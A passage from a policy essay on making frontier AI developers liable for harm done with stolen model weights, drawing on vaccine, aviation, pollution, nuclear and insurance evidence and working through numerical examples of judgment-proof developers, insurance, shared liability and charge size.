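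Flu vaccine also had few makers, even though Relias Media's *Flu shortage caused by liability fears?* reported very few lawsuits against them. That finding relied on a search by the trial lawyers' association, which had an interest in the result. *The National Childhood Vaccine Act* argues that Congress should have kept liability as an incentive for safety if liability was not the reason vaccines were disappearing.

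Demand also had a larger effect than liability. When Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began paying for certain vaccines, production rose by as much as 20 million doses a year. Kim and colleagues estimate that this kind of policy can have three to six times the effect of relief from lawsuits. Liability probably reduced vaccine production, but it was one of several causes, and the vaccine business was small compared with the rest of the drug market.

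Philipson, Sun and Goldman argue that when a regulator already determines how safe a medical product is, liability raises prices and restricts output without making the product safer, so limiting liability may be more efficient. This is persuasive for vaccines, because restricting output leaves more children unvaccinated, and they can catch a disease and infect others. But the frontier AI output that liability prevents would also have exposed outsiders to attacks, so restricting it could be an improvement.

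### Evidence from light aircraft

General aviation (civil flying outside the commercial airlines) has better data, but mostly about owners and pilots. The industry sold 15,000 or more aircraft a year in the 1970s, but sales fell by about 90 percent in the early 1980s. In Marginal Revolution's *Why Don't We Have Flying Cars?* (2024), the economist Alexander Tabarrok blames both a massive increase in liability and growing regulation by the Federal Aviation Administration.

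Before 1994, victims could sue makers over any aircraft they had ever built. Cessna, Beech and Piper had been producing aircraft since around 1930, and the average small aircraft was more than 24 years old. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended makers' liability for aircraft with fewer than 20 seats once they were 18 years old.

Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, cite figures that lawsuits against typical aircraft makers fell from a high of 900 a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001. Cessna and Beech, which had left the industry over liability concerns, soon resumed making small aircraft, and industry production rose substantially. The timing fits the liability explanation, but these figures cannot separate the Act's effect from that of other changes in the 1990s.

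Helland and Tabarrok's main study examines owners and pilots. When an aircraft turned 18, its owner and pilot lost the right to sue its maker after an accident. The maker could no longer change how the aircraft had been built, so the study could isolate how owners and pilots behaved when they had to bear more of the cost themselves.

The researchers sampled 20,000 of more than 210,000 aircraft and used records from 1982 to 2003. After the Act, the chance of an accident fell by about 11% for aircraft over 18 years old, relative to younger ones. Aircraft that turned 18 in later years showed almost the same reduction. When the researchers pretended that the Act had passed in 1987, the effect disappeared. Comparing only 17-year-old and 19-year-old aircraft gave a reduction of about 15%, but it was not statistically significant.

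In *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), Tabarrok cites a 13.6% reduction, a figure from the version published in 2012, and attributes most of the reduction to modest changes in how much people flew and how they flew.

The 2008 version reports that the share of aircraft still in active use fell by about 5%. Hours flown at night fell by 67%, although night flying had made up only 13% of the total. Average hours per aircraft also fell, but in the preferred estimates the change was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The activity data covered only two years after the Act.

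At night, 28% of flying accidents killed someone, compared with 15% during the day. Owners and pilots therefore cut back most on a particularly risky kind of flying and kept most of the rest. If developers responded the same way, they would give up a few especially dangerous models, or the most exposed ways of storing them, and keep training most of the others. But pilots risk their lives as well as their money, so they may respond more strongly than a company would.

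### Selling a product and holding a secret

Lederle could add $2.62 to the price of each dose because each dose could lead to a lawsuit. But a developer's charge comes from holding the weights and hardly changes when a customer asks one more question, so it is closer to a fixed cost and gives the developer little reason to raise the price of each answer. It mainly affects whether the developer decides to train or keep the model.

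In Shavell's taxi example, fares rise and passengers take somewhat fewer rides. A developer might change nothing over a wide range of charges, then cancel an entire model once the charge is high enough. This difference between developers and taxis is smaller if serving more customers means storing the weights at more sites.

Developers also can't estimate the charge from years of claims, as vaccine makers could, because there is no history of claims over stolen weights. They may ignore the charge until a court awards billions of dollars against one of them, and then cut back more than the risk justifies.

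Reduced activity would also be harder to measure. Helland and Tabarrok could track the effects of the 1994 Act because the government registers civil aircraft and records accidents. A developer can train a model and use it internally without telling the public. If developers announced fewer models after a new liability law, outsiders might not be able to tell whether they were training fewer models or keeping more of them secret.

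The closest parallel with stolen weights is the long life of aircraft. A maker that stopped production before 1994 could still be sued over aircraft it had sold decades earlier, and a developer that deletes a model remains liable for what a state does with a copy it has already stolen. Stopping does not remove these old liabilities, so they give a company that can pay them no reason to stop. The liability that a new aircraft or model could bring for years to come does discourage the company from building or training it.

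## When the harm is larger than the developer can pay

The calculations so far assume that a developer can pay whatever a court orders, but the worst uses of a stolen model could cost more than the company owns. A defendant is judgment-proof if its assets and insurance do not cover the full damages. Liability has less influence on such a company from the start, because it knows it will never pay the full amount.

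*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause an accident. That person treats damages of $100,000 exactly like damages of $30,000, because either would take everything they have. They may therefore take too little care, and may engage in risky activities that they should avoid. In another of Shavell's examples, an electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the company can lose no more than its assets.

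In the earlier notation, a strictly liable developer that can pay in full trains a model when its value, B, exceeds x + p(x)h. If the developer's assets, y, are smaller than the harm, h, it trains the model when B exceeds x + p(x)y, so the size of the harm no longer affects the decision.

### How far the charge falls

Ramakrishnan gives an example in which a catastrophe costs $200 billion and the developer has $5 billion in assets. If the chance of the catastrophe is 1%, the developer's expected charge should be $2 billion. But the developer can lose only $5 billion, so its expected charge is $50 million, a fortieth of what it should be.

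Leading developers are now worth much more than $5 billion. Funding rounds in February 2026 valued Anthropic at $380 billion and OpenAI at more than $700 billion. The table repeats the calculation for companies of about those sizes, still at a 1% risk. The two larger harms come from another of Ramakrishnan's examples.

| Developer's value | Charge if the harm is $200 billion | Charge if the harm is $1 trillion | Charge if the harm is $5 trillion |
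|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $0.05 billion | $0.05 billion | $0.05 billion |
| $380 billion | $2 billion | $3.8 billion | $3.8 billion |
| $700 billion | $2 billion | $7 billion | $7 billion |
| Enough to pay in full | $2 billion | $10 billion | $50 billion |

On these figures, the largest developers would face the full charge for a $200 billion catastrophe, and for the $20 billion thefts in the five-model example. But a developer worth $380 billion has no financial reason to prefer a model that could do $1 trillion of damage to one that could do $5 trillion, because both amounts exceed what it could pay. Yet holding a less dangerous model is one of the few ways it can reduce the harm if a state steals its model.

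The valuations also overstate how much a developer could pay in damages. Much of a developer's value comes from expected future profits, which could vanish if the attack drove customers away or led the government to restrict the company. If these effects alone would cut its value from $380 billion to $100 billion, liability puts only the remaining $100 billion at risk. Victims may collect even less, because lenders with a claim on particular assets, such as data centres, are paid first.

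### Whether negligence works better near insolvency

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives a developer in this position better incentives than strict liability does. Enough care lets the developer avoid a ruinous judgment altogether under negligence, but only makes one less likely under strict liability. Taking that care may therefore be worthwhile even for a company that could pay only a fraction of the damages. He adds that under negligence, a company's lawyers could tell its managers that good practice protects the company from bankruptcy, which they could not say under strict liability.

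Shavell reaches the same result in his model, except that a company with very few assets will be negligent anyway. Ramakrishnan's figures illustrate both points. The developer in his example chooses among three safety regimes, and with none of them in place, the risk of the $200 billion catastrophe is 2%.

| Safety regime | Cost ($ million) | Remaining risk | Cost plus expected harm ($ million) | Developer's expected cost under strict liability ($ million) |
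|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 |

The comprehensive regime is best for society, but a strictly liable developer with $5 billion in assets chooses the basic one. A negligence rule would improve on this if courts required the advanced regime, because the developer would rather spend $50 million and owe nothing than face an expected loss of $60 million. Ramakrishnan says that negligence also gives a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime. His numbers do not support that for a developer this poor, which would save at most $50 million in expected damages by spending another $190 million. It would need about $30 billion in assets before complying with a comprehensive standard made financial sense.

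Shavell's model, which favors negligence, treats care as effort that does not use up the injurer's money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that when care costs money, strict liability can produce more care than negligence. Security mostly costs money, so the advantage of negligence is less certain for AI developers than Shavell's model implies.

The advantage, whatever its size, depends on precautions that work. Suppose a developer in the five-model example is strictly liable, but victims can reach only $5 billion of its wealth. Liability for the first theft uses up all $5 billion, so later thefts cost the developer nothing more. If it trains all five models without security, there is an 83% chance of at least one theft, and it expects to lose $4.2 billion. Standard security would cut that to $3.5 billion but cost $1 billion, so the developer skips it. It also trains even the least valuable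 model, because doing so adds less than $0.4 billion to its expected losses. Net social value falls to minus $1 billion, the same as with no liability.

Under negligence, the same developer buys standard security. This costs $1 billion but saves it about $2 billion in expected damages, even if courts hold it liable only for thefts by criminals. It still trains five models, but net social value is $7 billion.

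That whole gain comes from keeping criminals out. If states are the only thieves and no security stops them, the developer trains all five models without useful security under either rule. If victims could collect up to $20 billion from the developer instead of $5 billion, strict liability would deter it from training the $1 billion model, while negligence would still deter it from training none of them. Near insolvency, negligence is therefore better only against thieves that security can stop.

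### Moving the risk into small companies

A company can also make itself judgment-proof on purpose by moving dangerous work into a separate company that owns very little. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied this in industries where workers' exposure to a hazard causes disease many years later, which gives companies time to restructure before the claims arrive. Using data on small firms entering the American economy between 1967 and 1980, they linked changes in liability in the early 1970s to substantial changes in how fast small corporations entered risky sectors. They concluded that divesting dangerous work in this way may be a significant problem.

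*Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) describes an extreme case. In 1973, Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company that two former Allied employees owned and ran. Kepone dust covered the plant floor, and both companies illegally discharged the chemical into the James River. Regulators fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, which it never paid because by then it was worth $32.

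Alberini and Austin tested how common this was with records of toxic spills from 1987 to 1995, a period in which the number of states with strict liability for polluters rose from 27 to 40. States with worse spills were more likely to adopt strict liability, which at first hid its effect. After allowing for this, they found that strict liability made spills less serious. They also found signs that companies were leaving riskier processes to smaller firms. A later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* concludes more cautiously that small firms may have specialised in riskier work, but that their number did not necessarily grow in response to the law.

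More recently, *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) studied a Supreme Court decision that gave some parent companies stronger protection from their subsidiaries' clean-up costs. Those subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9%, apparently because they invested less in pollution controls and not because they produced more. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports that one extra corporate layer is associated with 39% more toxic emissions. This is a correlation, and companies with dirtier plants may simply have more layers.

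The evidence that companies use separate firms to avoid paying for harm is therefore fairly good, but much of it concerns how carefully they operate. The evidence is weaker on whether they also do more of the dangerous activity, which is the question that matters most for theft by a state.

A rich parent company could pay to train a frontier model and leave the weights with a subsidiary that had few other assets. Shavell suggests making other parties liable if they have assets and can control the injurer, and the ARCH Act's rule on companies with day-to-day authority would make many parents liable in this way. But the bill exempts passive investors, which leaves another way to avoid liability. Several developers work closely with much larger cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, and strict liability would give those companies a reason to fund frontier training without running it.

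### What a cap on liability is worth

Insolvency limits a developer's liability at a level no legislature chose. Congress did set a limit for American nuclear power, through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which provides two layers of compensation (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Owners insure each reactor for $500 million. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts this second layer at about $15 billion, with 95 reactors in the pool. If that runs out, Congress decides whether to provide more.

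A liability cap is a subsidy, because operators do not have to insure against harm above it. Estimates of the subsidy vary widely. A fact sheet from NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, cites a 1975 government estimate of between $317,000 and $403,000 per reactor per year, in 2001 dollars. In 1990, the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell inferred figures as high as $33 million, also in 2001 dollars, from the premiums operators were paying. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, replied that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten.

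Anthony Heyes later disowned both results in Regulation (2002). He called them unreliable at best because they assumed that someone inside the insurance companies knew the true risk and had priced it correctly, and he thought nobody did. His own estimates of the subsidy ranged from half a cent to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* used engineering studies of reactor accidents, instead of premiums, to estimate a subsidy of about $600,000 per reactor per year, less than 1% of the cost of power from a new plant. The accident it describes would cost $500 billion and happen three times in 100 million years, which comes to only $15,000 a year. Either other accidents make up the rest of the $600,000 or one of the published figures is wrong.

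In Ramakrishnan's example, insolvency gives the developer a subsidy of $1.95 billion, the difference between the full charge and the charge the developer takes into account. That figure depends on the assumed 1% risk. Experts disagreed about the size of the nuclear subsidy by a factor of up to about 100, even with engineering studies and decades of reactor operation to draw on. Estimates for stolen models would be based on much less evidence.

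### Punitive damages in smaller cases

In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil suggests a way to charge developers for risking harm too large for them to pay for. If an AI system causes harm that its developer can pay for but that could have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) for the larger disaster the developer risked. Juries would not have to estimate that risk precisely, as long as their estimates were not consistently too high or too low.

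Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that a state uses a stolen model for an attack that does $1 billion in damage, and a 1% chance that it uses one for an attack that does $200 billion. The full expected charge is $2.1 billion a year. A developer with $50 billion would expect to pay only $0.6 billion, because it could pay no more than $50 billion for the larger attack. If courts added $15 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller attack happened, the expected charge would return to $2.1 billion.

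A developer with $5 billion could not pay the extra damages either. Its expected charge would rise from $0.15 billion to $0.55 billion, about a quarter of what it should be. The method therefore works when a company can survive several small disasters and small disasters are much more common than large ones.

The proposal suits theft in one respect, because Weil would increase damages most when the steps that prevent the smaller harm would also prevent the larger one. Both attacks in the example begin with the theft of a model, so a developer that does not train the model prevents both.

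But a state may never carry out the smaller attack. A criminal gang with a stolen model would probably start using it for money straight away, and its victims could sue. An intelligence service might keep the model for a war, and then the first attack anyone can trace would be the one that bankrupts the developer.

The law also restricts punitive damages. Weil says that they currently require malice or recklessness, which a developer with sound security has not shown. The Constitution limits how far they can exceed the victim's loss, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten times the loss or more will survive. The example requires 15 times the loss. A legislature could remove the recklessness requirement but not the constitutional limit.

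### Compulsory insurance

A developer that cannot pay for a catastrophe has little reason to insure against one. If Shavell's man with $30,000 bought $100,000 of coverage, 70% of his premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on his victims. Legislatures often require insurance for this reason, as most American states do for car owners.

Shavell's analysis suggests that compulsory insurance could work well when the risk is theft by a state. If a company has to buy full cover at a fair price, the premium equals the expected harm, so the company carries on the activity only when it is worth at least that much. This holds even if the insurer cannot tell how careful the company is. However, a fully insured company has no reason to take precautions if they don't lower its premium. This matters little when the attacker is a top-tier state that precautions are unlikely to stop. It matters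 more with criminals, but an insurer could check for standard security before selling a policy.

A 2001 Texas law that required oil and gas drillers to buy insurance for damage beyond their own assets provides some evidence. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that small drillers then produced less and did much less environmental damage. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records, but some high-cost production stopped altogether, including some that may have cost society more than it was worth. A charge on frontier models is meant to produce this kind of cut in activity.

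The law worked partly because insurers had evidence of each driller's risk. According to the American Economic Association, they based premiums on the driller's finances and safety record. With no claims history for stolen model weights, insurers might set premiums far too high or too low.

Insurers also could not sell enough cover. In the AXRP interview, Weil said that policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. At a fair price and a 1% risk, that much cover would cost $100 million. A developer with $5 billion already counts $50 million in expected losses, so its total charge would be $150 million, only 7.5% of the full $2 billion.

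A legislature could instead bar companies from training frontier models unless they have enough money of their own. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements can shut out companies that ought to be allowed to operate. A developer with $100 billion could easily afford a charge of $2 billion a year, but a $200 billion asset requirement would exclude it.

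### Whether insurers would cover theft by a state

Insurers have long refused to cover war because it can damage so many policyholders at once, and they have begun to treat large state cyberattacks the same way. Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London, the largest market for unusual risks, has required its standalone cyber policies to exclude war and state-backed cyberattacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function.

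Lloyd's acted while insurers were in court over the wording of older exclusions. In 2017, malware that the American government blamed on the Russian military spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including the drug maker Merck. Merck's property insurers said their exclusion for warlike acts applied. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court disagreed, partly because Merck was a civilian company far from any fighting. Newer exclusions mention cyberattacks explicitly, so policyholders will find them harder to challenge.

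An exclusion like Lloyd's would probably not apply to the theft of a model, since copying a file does not disrupt the country, but it might apply to the nine-day power cut. A developer's policy could then pay for investigating the break-in and replacing its servers, but not for the harm to patients, the losses at factories or the burst pipes.

To win against the developer, the victims have to prove that a state stole the model and used it in the attack. That proof would also help the insurer show that the exclusion applied, so a stronger case against the developer would make it less likely that insurance would pay them.

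A legislature could forbid the exclusion, but it could not easily force insurers to sell a policy they thought might ruin them. After the September 11 attacks, Congress required insurers to offer terrorism coverage and agreed to share the largest losses. A similar arrangement for stolen models would compensate victims, but it would slow training only if the government charged developers for its share of the risk. The Price-Anderson Act, which governs nuclear liability, is not a useful precedent here because it excludes claims that arise from an act of war.

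Kierans and colleagues, who use the Act as a model for AI, note that nuclear operators are liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate. That condition works like a negligence rule, so it would not slow training.

### Making developers pay for one another

If no single developer can pay and insurers will not, the rest of the industry could. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when a frontier developer causes a catastrophe it cannot fully pay for, the other frontier developers should cover the rest. The second layer of nuclear compensation already works somewhat like this, though nuclear operators pay equal amounts per reactor. Friedman would make riskier developers pay more, using a formula based on factors such as computing power and revenue.

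Friedman worries that a developer might take more risks if its rivals had to help pay for the harm it caused. His simplest safeguard is to make the rivals pay only after the responsible company has used up all its assets. He also considers making them pay before that point, in case the company that would go bankrupt is close to an important safety breakthrough or a foreign competitor might buy what was left of it.

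If five developers with $5 billion each shared liability, they could pay $25 billion towards a $200 billion catastrophe, an eighth of the total instead of the fortieth that one could pay alone. This helps victims more than it slows training. If a state steals a company's model, that company still loses only its own $5 billion, so its expected liability from training the model stays at $50 million. Its rivals together bear up to $200 million of additional expected cost, but they cannot cancel its training run.

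Friedman expects a developer's rivals to put pressure on it through shared safety standards, outside audits and mutual insurance. That should help with precautions that work. For example, rivals could insist on standard security. They would also have a reason to share the cost of inventing better security, since each would gain if the others became harder to steal from.

Developers would find it harder to press one another to train less. An agreement among competitors to hold back their best models looks much like a cartel, and the antitrust exemption that Friedman suggests would have to be broad enough to cover it. The payment formula might do more to limit training. If each company's share rose with the computing power it used, a developer that trained smaller models would owe less after a theft from a rival. It would then have a reason to hold back without any agreement, unless its share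 would bankrupt it either way.

With only a handful of members, the pool would also be fragile. A nuclear accident usually leaves the other reactors' owners able to pay, but one flaw in software that every developer uses could let a state break into several of them in the same month. The companies meant to cover the excess might then face ruinous judgments of their own.

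## How large the charge should be

The charge should equal the expected harm that a model adds through theft, minus the model's benefits to people who don't pay for it. A $4 billion charge on a model that adds $0.5 billion of expected harm would stop work worth doing, and if the amounts were reversed, the charge would stop very little. Insurance, asset requirements and shared liability would bring what a developer pays closer to the damages a court awards, but those damages may be the wrong amount.

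### The harm a theft adds

A state that steals a model might soon have built or downloaded an equally good one anyway. In that case, the theft adds only the harm that the state does with the stolen model before it would have obtained the other one.

Suppose a state could be expected to do $10 billion of harm a year with a certain model. If the state would otherwise have had an equal model three months later, stealing this one adds $2.5 billion of harm. If it would otherwise have taken two years, the theft adds $20 billion, the figure used in the five-model example. With standard security and a 21% chance of theft, the expected charge per model is about $0.5 billion for the three-month lead and $4.2 billion for the two-year lead.

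That difference determines whether liability slows training. With a three-month lead, each of the five models costs the developer about $0.7 billion, including $0.2 billion for security, so it trains all five, even the one worth $1 billion. With a two-year lead, it trains only three. For simplicity, this assumes that criminals could also download an equal model after the same delay, and that the models' commercial value stays the same, although a shorter lead would also reduce that value.

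The harm may also stop growing before the lead ends, because defenders catch up. Suppose they need six months to fix the flaws that a new model can find, and a state that steals the model on its first day can do $5 billion of harm before the flaws are gone. If the state was two years from having an equal model of its own, the theft adds the whole $5 billion. If it was three months away, the theft adds $2.5 billion, because the state could have done the rest with its own model.

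Sometimes a theft only makes an attack happen sooner. If the state would have caused the same $20 billion power cut three months later with its own model, the theft costs the victims about $0.24 billion at a discount rate of 5% a year.

A court would come close to measuring the added harm if it asked whether each attack would have happened without the stolen model. But the answer depends on what a foreign government's secret models could do at the time, and neither side is likely to have that evidence. If the court asked only whether the attackers had used the stolen copy, and they used it for two years, a developer with a three-month lead would pay $20 billion, eight times the added harm. A developer that expected this would give up two models worth $4 billion in total, although they would have cost society only about $1.5 billion.

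### How long the lead is

A state can download an open-weight model without stealing it, so the best open-weight models limit how much of a lead a theft can give. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap from the day a publicly available closed model first matched the open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Using a different index, the research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026.

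The gap in hacking ability is longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

British and American government institutes tested an earlier Chinese model, Kimi K3, in July 2026 and found it far behind top American models in cyberattack ability. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a benchmark that requires a model to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for top American models, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). Yet on Raschka's general measure, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind when it came out.

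Hacking is the ability that matters most in an attack on a power grid, so six or seven months is a better estimate of the lead than three. At $10 billion of harm a year, a theft would then add $5 billion to $6 billion in harm. The expected charge would be a little over $1 billion per model, which would stop only the least valuable of the five.

Public test scores may also understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public data, but eight to ten months on those with private data, possibly because developers can tune their models, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. The gap could also grow. Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as export controls and a crackdown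 on distillation take effect.

These comparisons leave out secret models on both sides. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and an intruder could steal such a model months before its release. The attacking state may have secret models too, which would shorten the lead. Even so, two years is far longer than any of these estimates. A lead that long would probably require the rival's progress to stall, or American developers to keep their best models private for much longer than they seem to now.

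A stolen model could also help the state build its own next model. According to Ramakrishnan, developers mainly use their models internally to improve and automate AI research, and the state could do the same. The theft might then keep causing harm after the original lead had ended.

### Benefits that others don't pay for

Ramakrishnan's main economic objection to strict liability is that it makes developers pay for all the harm they cause even though they collect only part of the benefit. He thinks the problem is especially serious for frontier models because, like computers and the internet, they have many uses. One of his examples is a chatbot that helps doctors diagnose patients. If the developer had to pay whenever a reasonable suggestion turned out to be wrong, the developer might not offer the chatbot, and the patients it would have helped would lose out.

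Suppose that, with the two-year lead, each of the five models also gives other people $2 billion of benefits that the developer isn't paid for. The $3 billion model is then worth $5 billion to society and costs $4.4 billion, so the developer should train it, but strict liability would prevent this. The right net charge is $2.2 billion, which is the $4.2 billion of expected harm minus the $2 billion of unpaid benefits.

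| Rule | Models trained | Net social value if others gain $2 billion per model ($ billion) | Net social value if others gain $3 billion per model ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | 5 | 17.0 | 22.0 |
| Strict liability | 3 | 17.8 | 20.8 |
| Strict liability with a subsidy equal to the unpaid benefits | 4 | 18.4 | 22.4 |

Strict liability alone overcharges a developer by the value of the benefits others receive without paying. Negligence charges a careful developer nothing, so it undercharges by any expected harm in excess of those benefits. In this example, strict liability does better when others gain $2 billion per model, and negligence does better when they gain $3 billion.

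The length of the lead affects the benefits as well as the harm. If people could download an equally good model three months later, the developer's model gives them only three months of extra benefit. At $1 billion a year, that benefit is worth $0.25 billion instead of $2 billion, and the right net charge falls from $2.2 billion to about $0.3 billion. With a lead of six or seven months, the net charge would be about $0.6 billion, too little to stop even the $1 billion model.

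Shavell and Weil would keep strict liability and subsidise the benefits separately. Weil suggests grants, tax credits and prizes for the kinds of AI development that help other people. A separate subsidy is better than reducing the damages, because a developer that invented better security would still save the full amount of any harm it prevented.

Ramakrishnan doubts that a government could work out the right subsidy for a technology with so many unpredictable uses, since this would be hard even for cars. He also argues that a general subsidy would not stop developers from making their models too cautious. If a user asked for code that was probably harmless but could help an attacker, a developer that had to pay for any misuse would want its model to refuse, however generous the subsidy. A subsidy could correct this only if it rewarded particular abilities in particular circumstances, and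 he thinks legislatures are unlikely to create one like that. He prefers negligence partly because judges can dismiss whole categories of claims when liability would do the public too much harm.

An older reply would reject the subsidy altogether. In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), an English judge wrote that if a dangerous machine does not earn enough to pay for the damage it does, the public is better off without it. Ramakrishnan answers that this expects too much of real markets, where liability has probably driven out valuable vaccines. The judge's reasoning also works only if the owner's earnings reflect everything the machine is worth to other people.

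### Models kept inside the company

Ramakrishnan's argument is mostly about models that customers use, and part of it does not apply to theft. Liability for theft gives a developer no reason to make its chatbot less helpful by having it refuse more questions, because a thief can train the refusals out of a stolen copy. It does affect larger decisions, such as whether to train a model and how long to keep it. A simple subsidy for each model could offset that effect, though estimating the benefits would be just as hard.

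A model that only the developer uses may also bring other people fewer benefits. Ramakrishnan says developers use internal models to do AI research and to test and monitor other models, and might one day use them to trade on financial markets. Trading profits would go to the company, so they would not justify a lower charge. Safety research could help everyone if the company published it, and better products help customers later. A state can still steal a model that sits unused on a server, even though the model benefits nobody there.

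The net charge should therefore often be highest between the end of training and release, when the model is furthest ahead of what a state could get elsewhere and the public benefits least from it. Selling access would benefit the public more without giving customers the weights. Customers could misuse the model, but that is a separate risk from theft.

### The value to national defence

Frontier models in the United States may also help the country defend itself. Ramakrishnan describes how Anthropic gave the operators of critical infrastructure early access to a powerful model, which lets them fix flaws before attackers can exploit them. In April 2026, the company said one of its newest models had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Most people whose computers become safer this way pay the developer nothing. If the government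 pays for the work, though, the developer already counts that benefit, so only the unpaid part should reduce the charge.

Some of a model's defence value would survive a theft, even though the rival would then have the same model. Flaws that defenders have already fixed stay fixed, and a country is safer with a model as good as its rival's than with a worse one. But the country would lose the advantage of having a model that its rival lacks. Ramakrishnan warns, in discussing open-weight models, that foreign adversaries could use American models to strengthen their own military and intelligence services, and a stolen model would serve them just as well.

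Suppose a model is worth $6 billion to national defence if the rival doesn't have it and $2 billion if the rival does. With a 20% chance of theft, its expected defence value is $5.2 billion. With an 80% chance, it is $2.8 billion. Someone who thinks a state will almost certainly steal the model should therefore count little more than $2 billion. The harm the rival does with its copy is already part of the expected damages, so it should not also reduce the defence value.

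### Harm that nobody traces

The calculations so far assume that victims can always prove which model the attackers used. When they sometimes can't, ordinary damages are too low. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, set out the standard correction, which is to divide the damages by the probability that a court will hold the injurer liable. If victims can prove their case in half of all thefts, a developer should pay $40 billion for a proven theft that did $20 billion of harm, so that it pays $20 billion per theft on average.

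The multiplier corrects only for harm that might escape liability. Polinsky and Shavell gave the Exxon Valdez oil spill as a case that needed no multiplier, because everyone knew whose tanker it was. A nine-day power cut is just as visible, but its connection to a stolen model is harder to see.

A fixed multiplier would also increase a developer's gain from hiding a theft. If poor records cut the chance of proof from 50% to 25%, the developer's expected payment for a theft with $20 billion in damages falls by $5 billion without a multiplier, but by $10 billion if courts always double the damages. Courts could prevent this by quadrupling the damages for a developer whose poor records had halved the chance of proof, but they would need to know how much the records had reduced that chance.

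If victims can prove only one theft in ten, the correct award is ten times their loss, with nine-tenths of it in punitive damages. That ratio of punitive to compensatory damages is close to the constitutional limit. For a theft that causes $20 billion in losses, the award would be $200 billion, more than many developers could pay.

### How uncertain the charge is

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely a state is to steal a model or how much harm the theft would cause. Suppose experts can say only that the chance of theft is between 3% and 30%, and that a theft would add between $6 billion and $60 billion of harm. The table gives the expected charge for theft by states and the number of the five models that a strictly liable developer would train after paying $0.2 billion per model for security. It leaves out theft by criminals and any benefits the developer isn't paid for.

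| Chance of theft | $6 billion of harm | $20 billion of harm | $60 billion of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $0.18 billion, 5 models | $0.6 billion, 5 models | $1.8 billion, 4 models |
| 10% | $0.6 billion, 5 models | $2 billion, 4 models | $6 billion, 2 models |
| 30% | $1.8 billion, 4 models | $6 billion, 2 models | $18 billion, no models |

Each estimate is uncertain by a factor of ten, so the charge is uncertain by a factor of 100. The developer should train all five models or none, depending on which figures are right.

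If the nine combinations are equally likely, the average charge is $4.1 billion, about twice the $2 billion in the middle of the table. Almost half of that average comes from the worst combination. A legislature that had to set one figure in advance should use the average, because the middle figure gives too little weight to the worst outcomes. The most dangerous models are probably also the most likely targets, which would raise the average further.

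Under strict liability, a court can measure the harm after an attack, without estimating the chance of theft. But a developer has to estimate both the chance of theft and the harm before it decides whether to train. The charge will therefore do least to restrain the developers that most underestimate the danger.

### Charging too much or too little

In the five-model example, with a two-year lead and no unpaid benefits, the right charge is $4.2 billion per model. The next table shows what happens with other charges, assuming the developer always buys standard security.

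| Charge per model | Models trained | Net social value ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 7.0 |
| $2.1 billion (half the right charge) | 4 | 10.4 |
| $4.2 billion (the right charge) | 3 | 11.8 |
| $8.4 billion (double the right charge) | 1 | 7.6 |
| $42 billion (ten times the right charge) | 0 | 0 |

Setting the charge at twice the right level does three times as much damage as setting it at half that level. This is because a charge that is too high makes the developer give up models that are worth far more than they cost, while one that is too low leads it to also train its least valuable models, which cost society somewhat more than they are worth.

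The opposite is true if thefts do much more harm. If each theft caused $60 billion of harm, every model would cost society $12.8 billion, which is more than the best one is worth. Training all five would leave society $35 billion worse off. A charge ten times too high would do no damage, because the developer should not train any of them anyway. The case for a high charge therefore depends on how likely the very large harms are, and uncertainty alone is not a good reason to set one.

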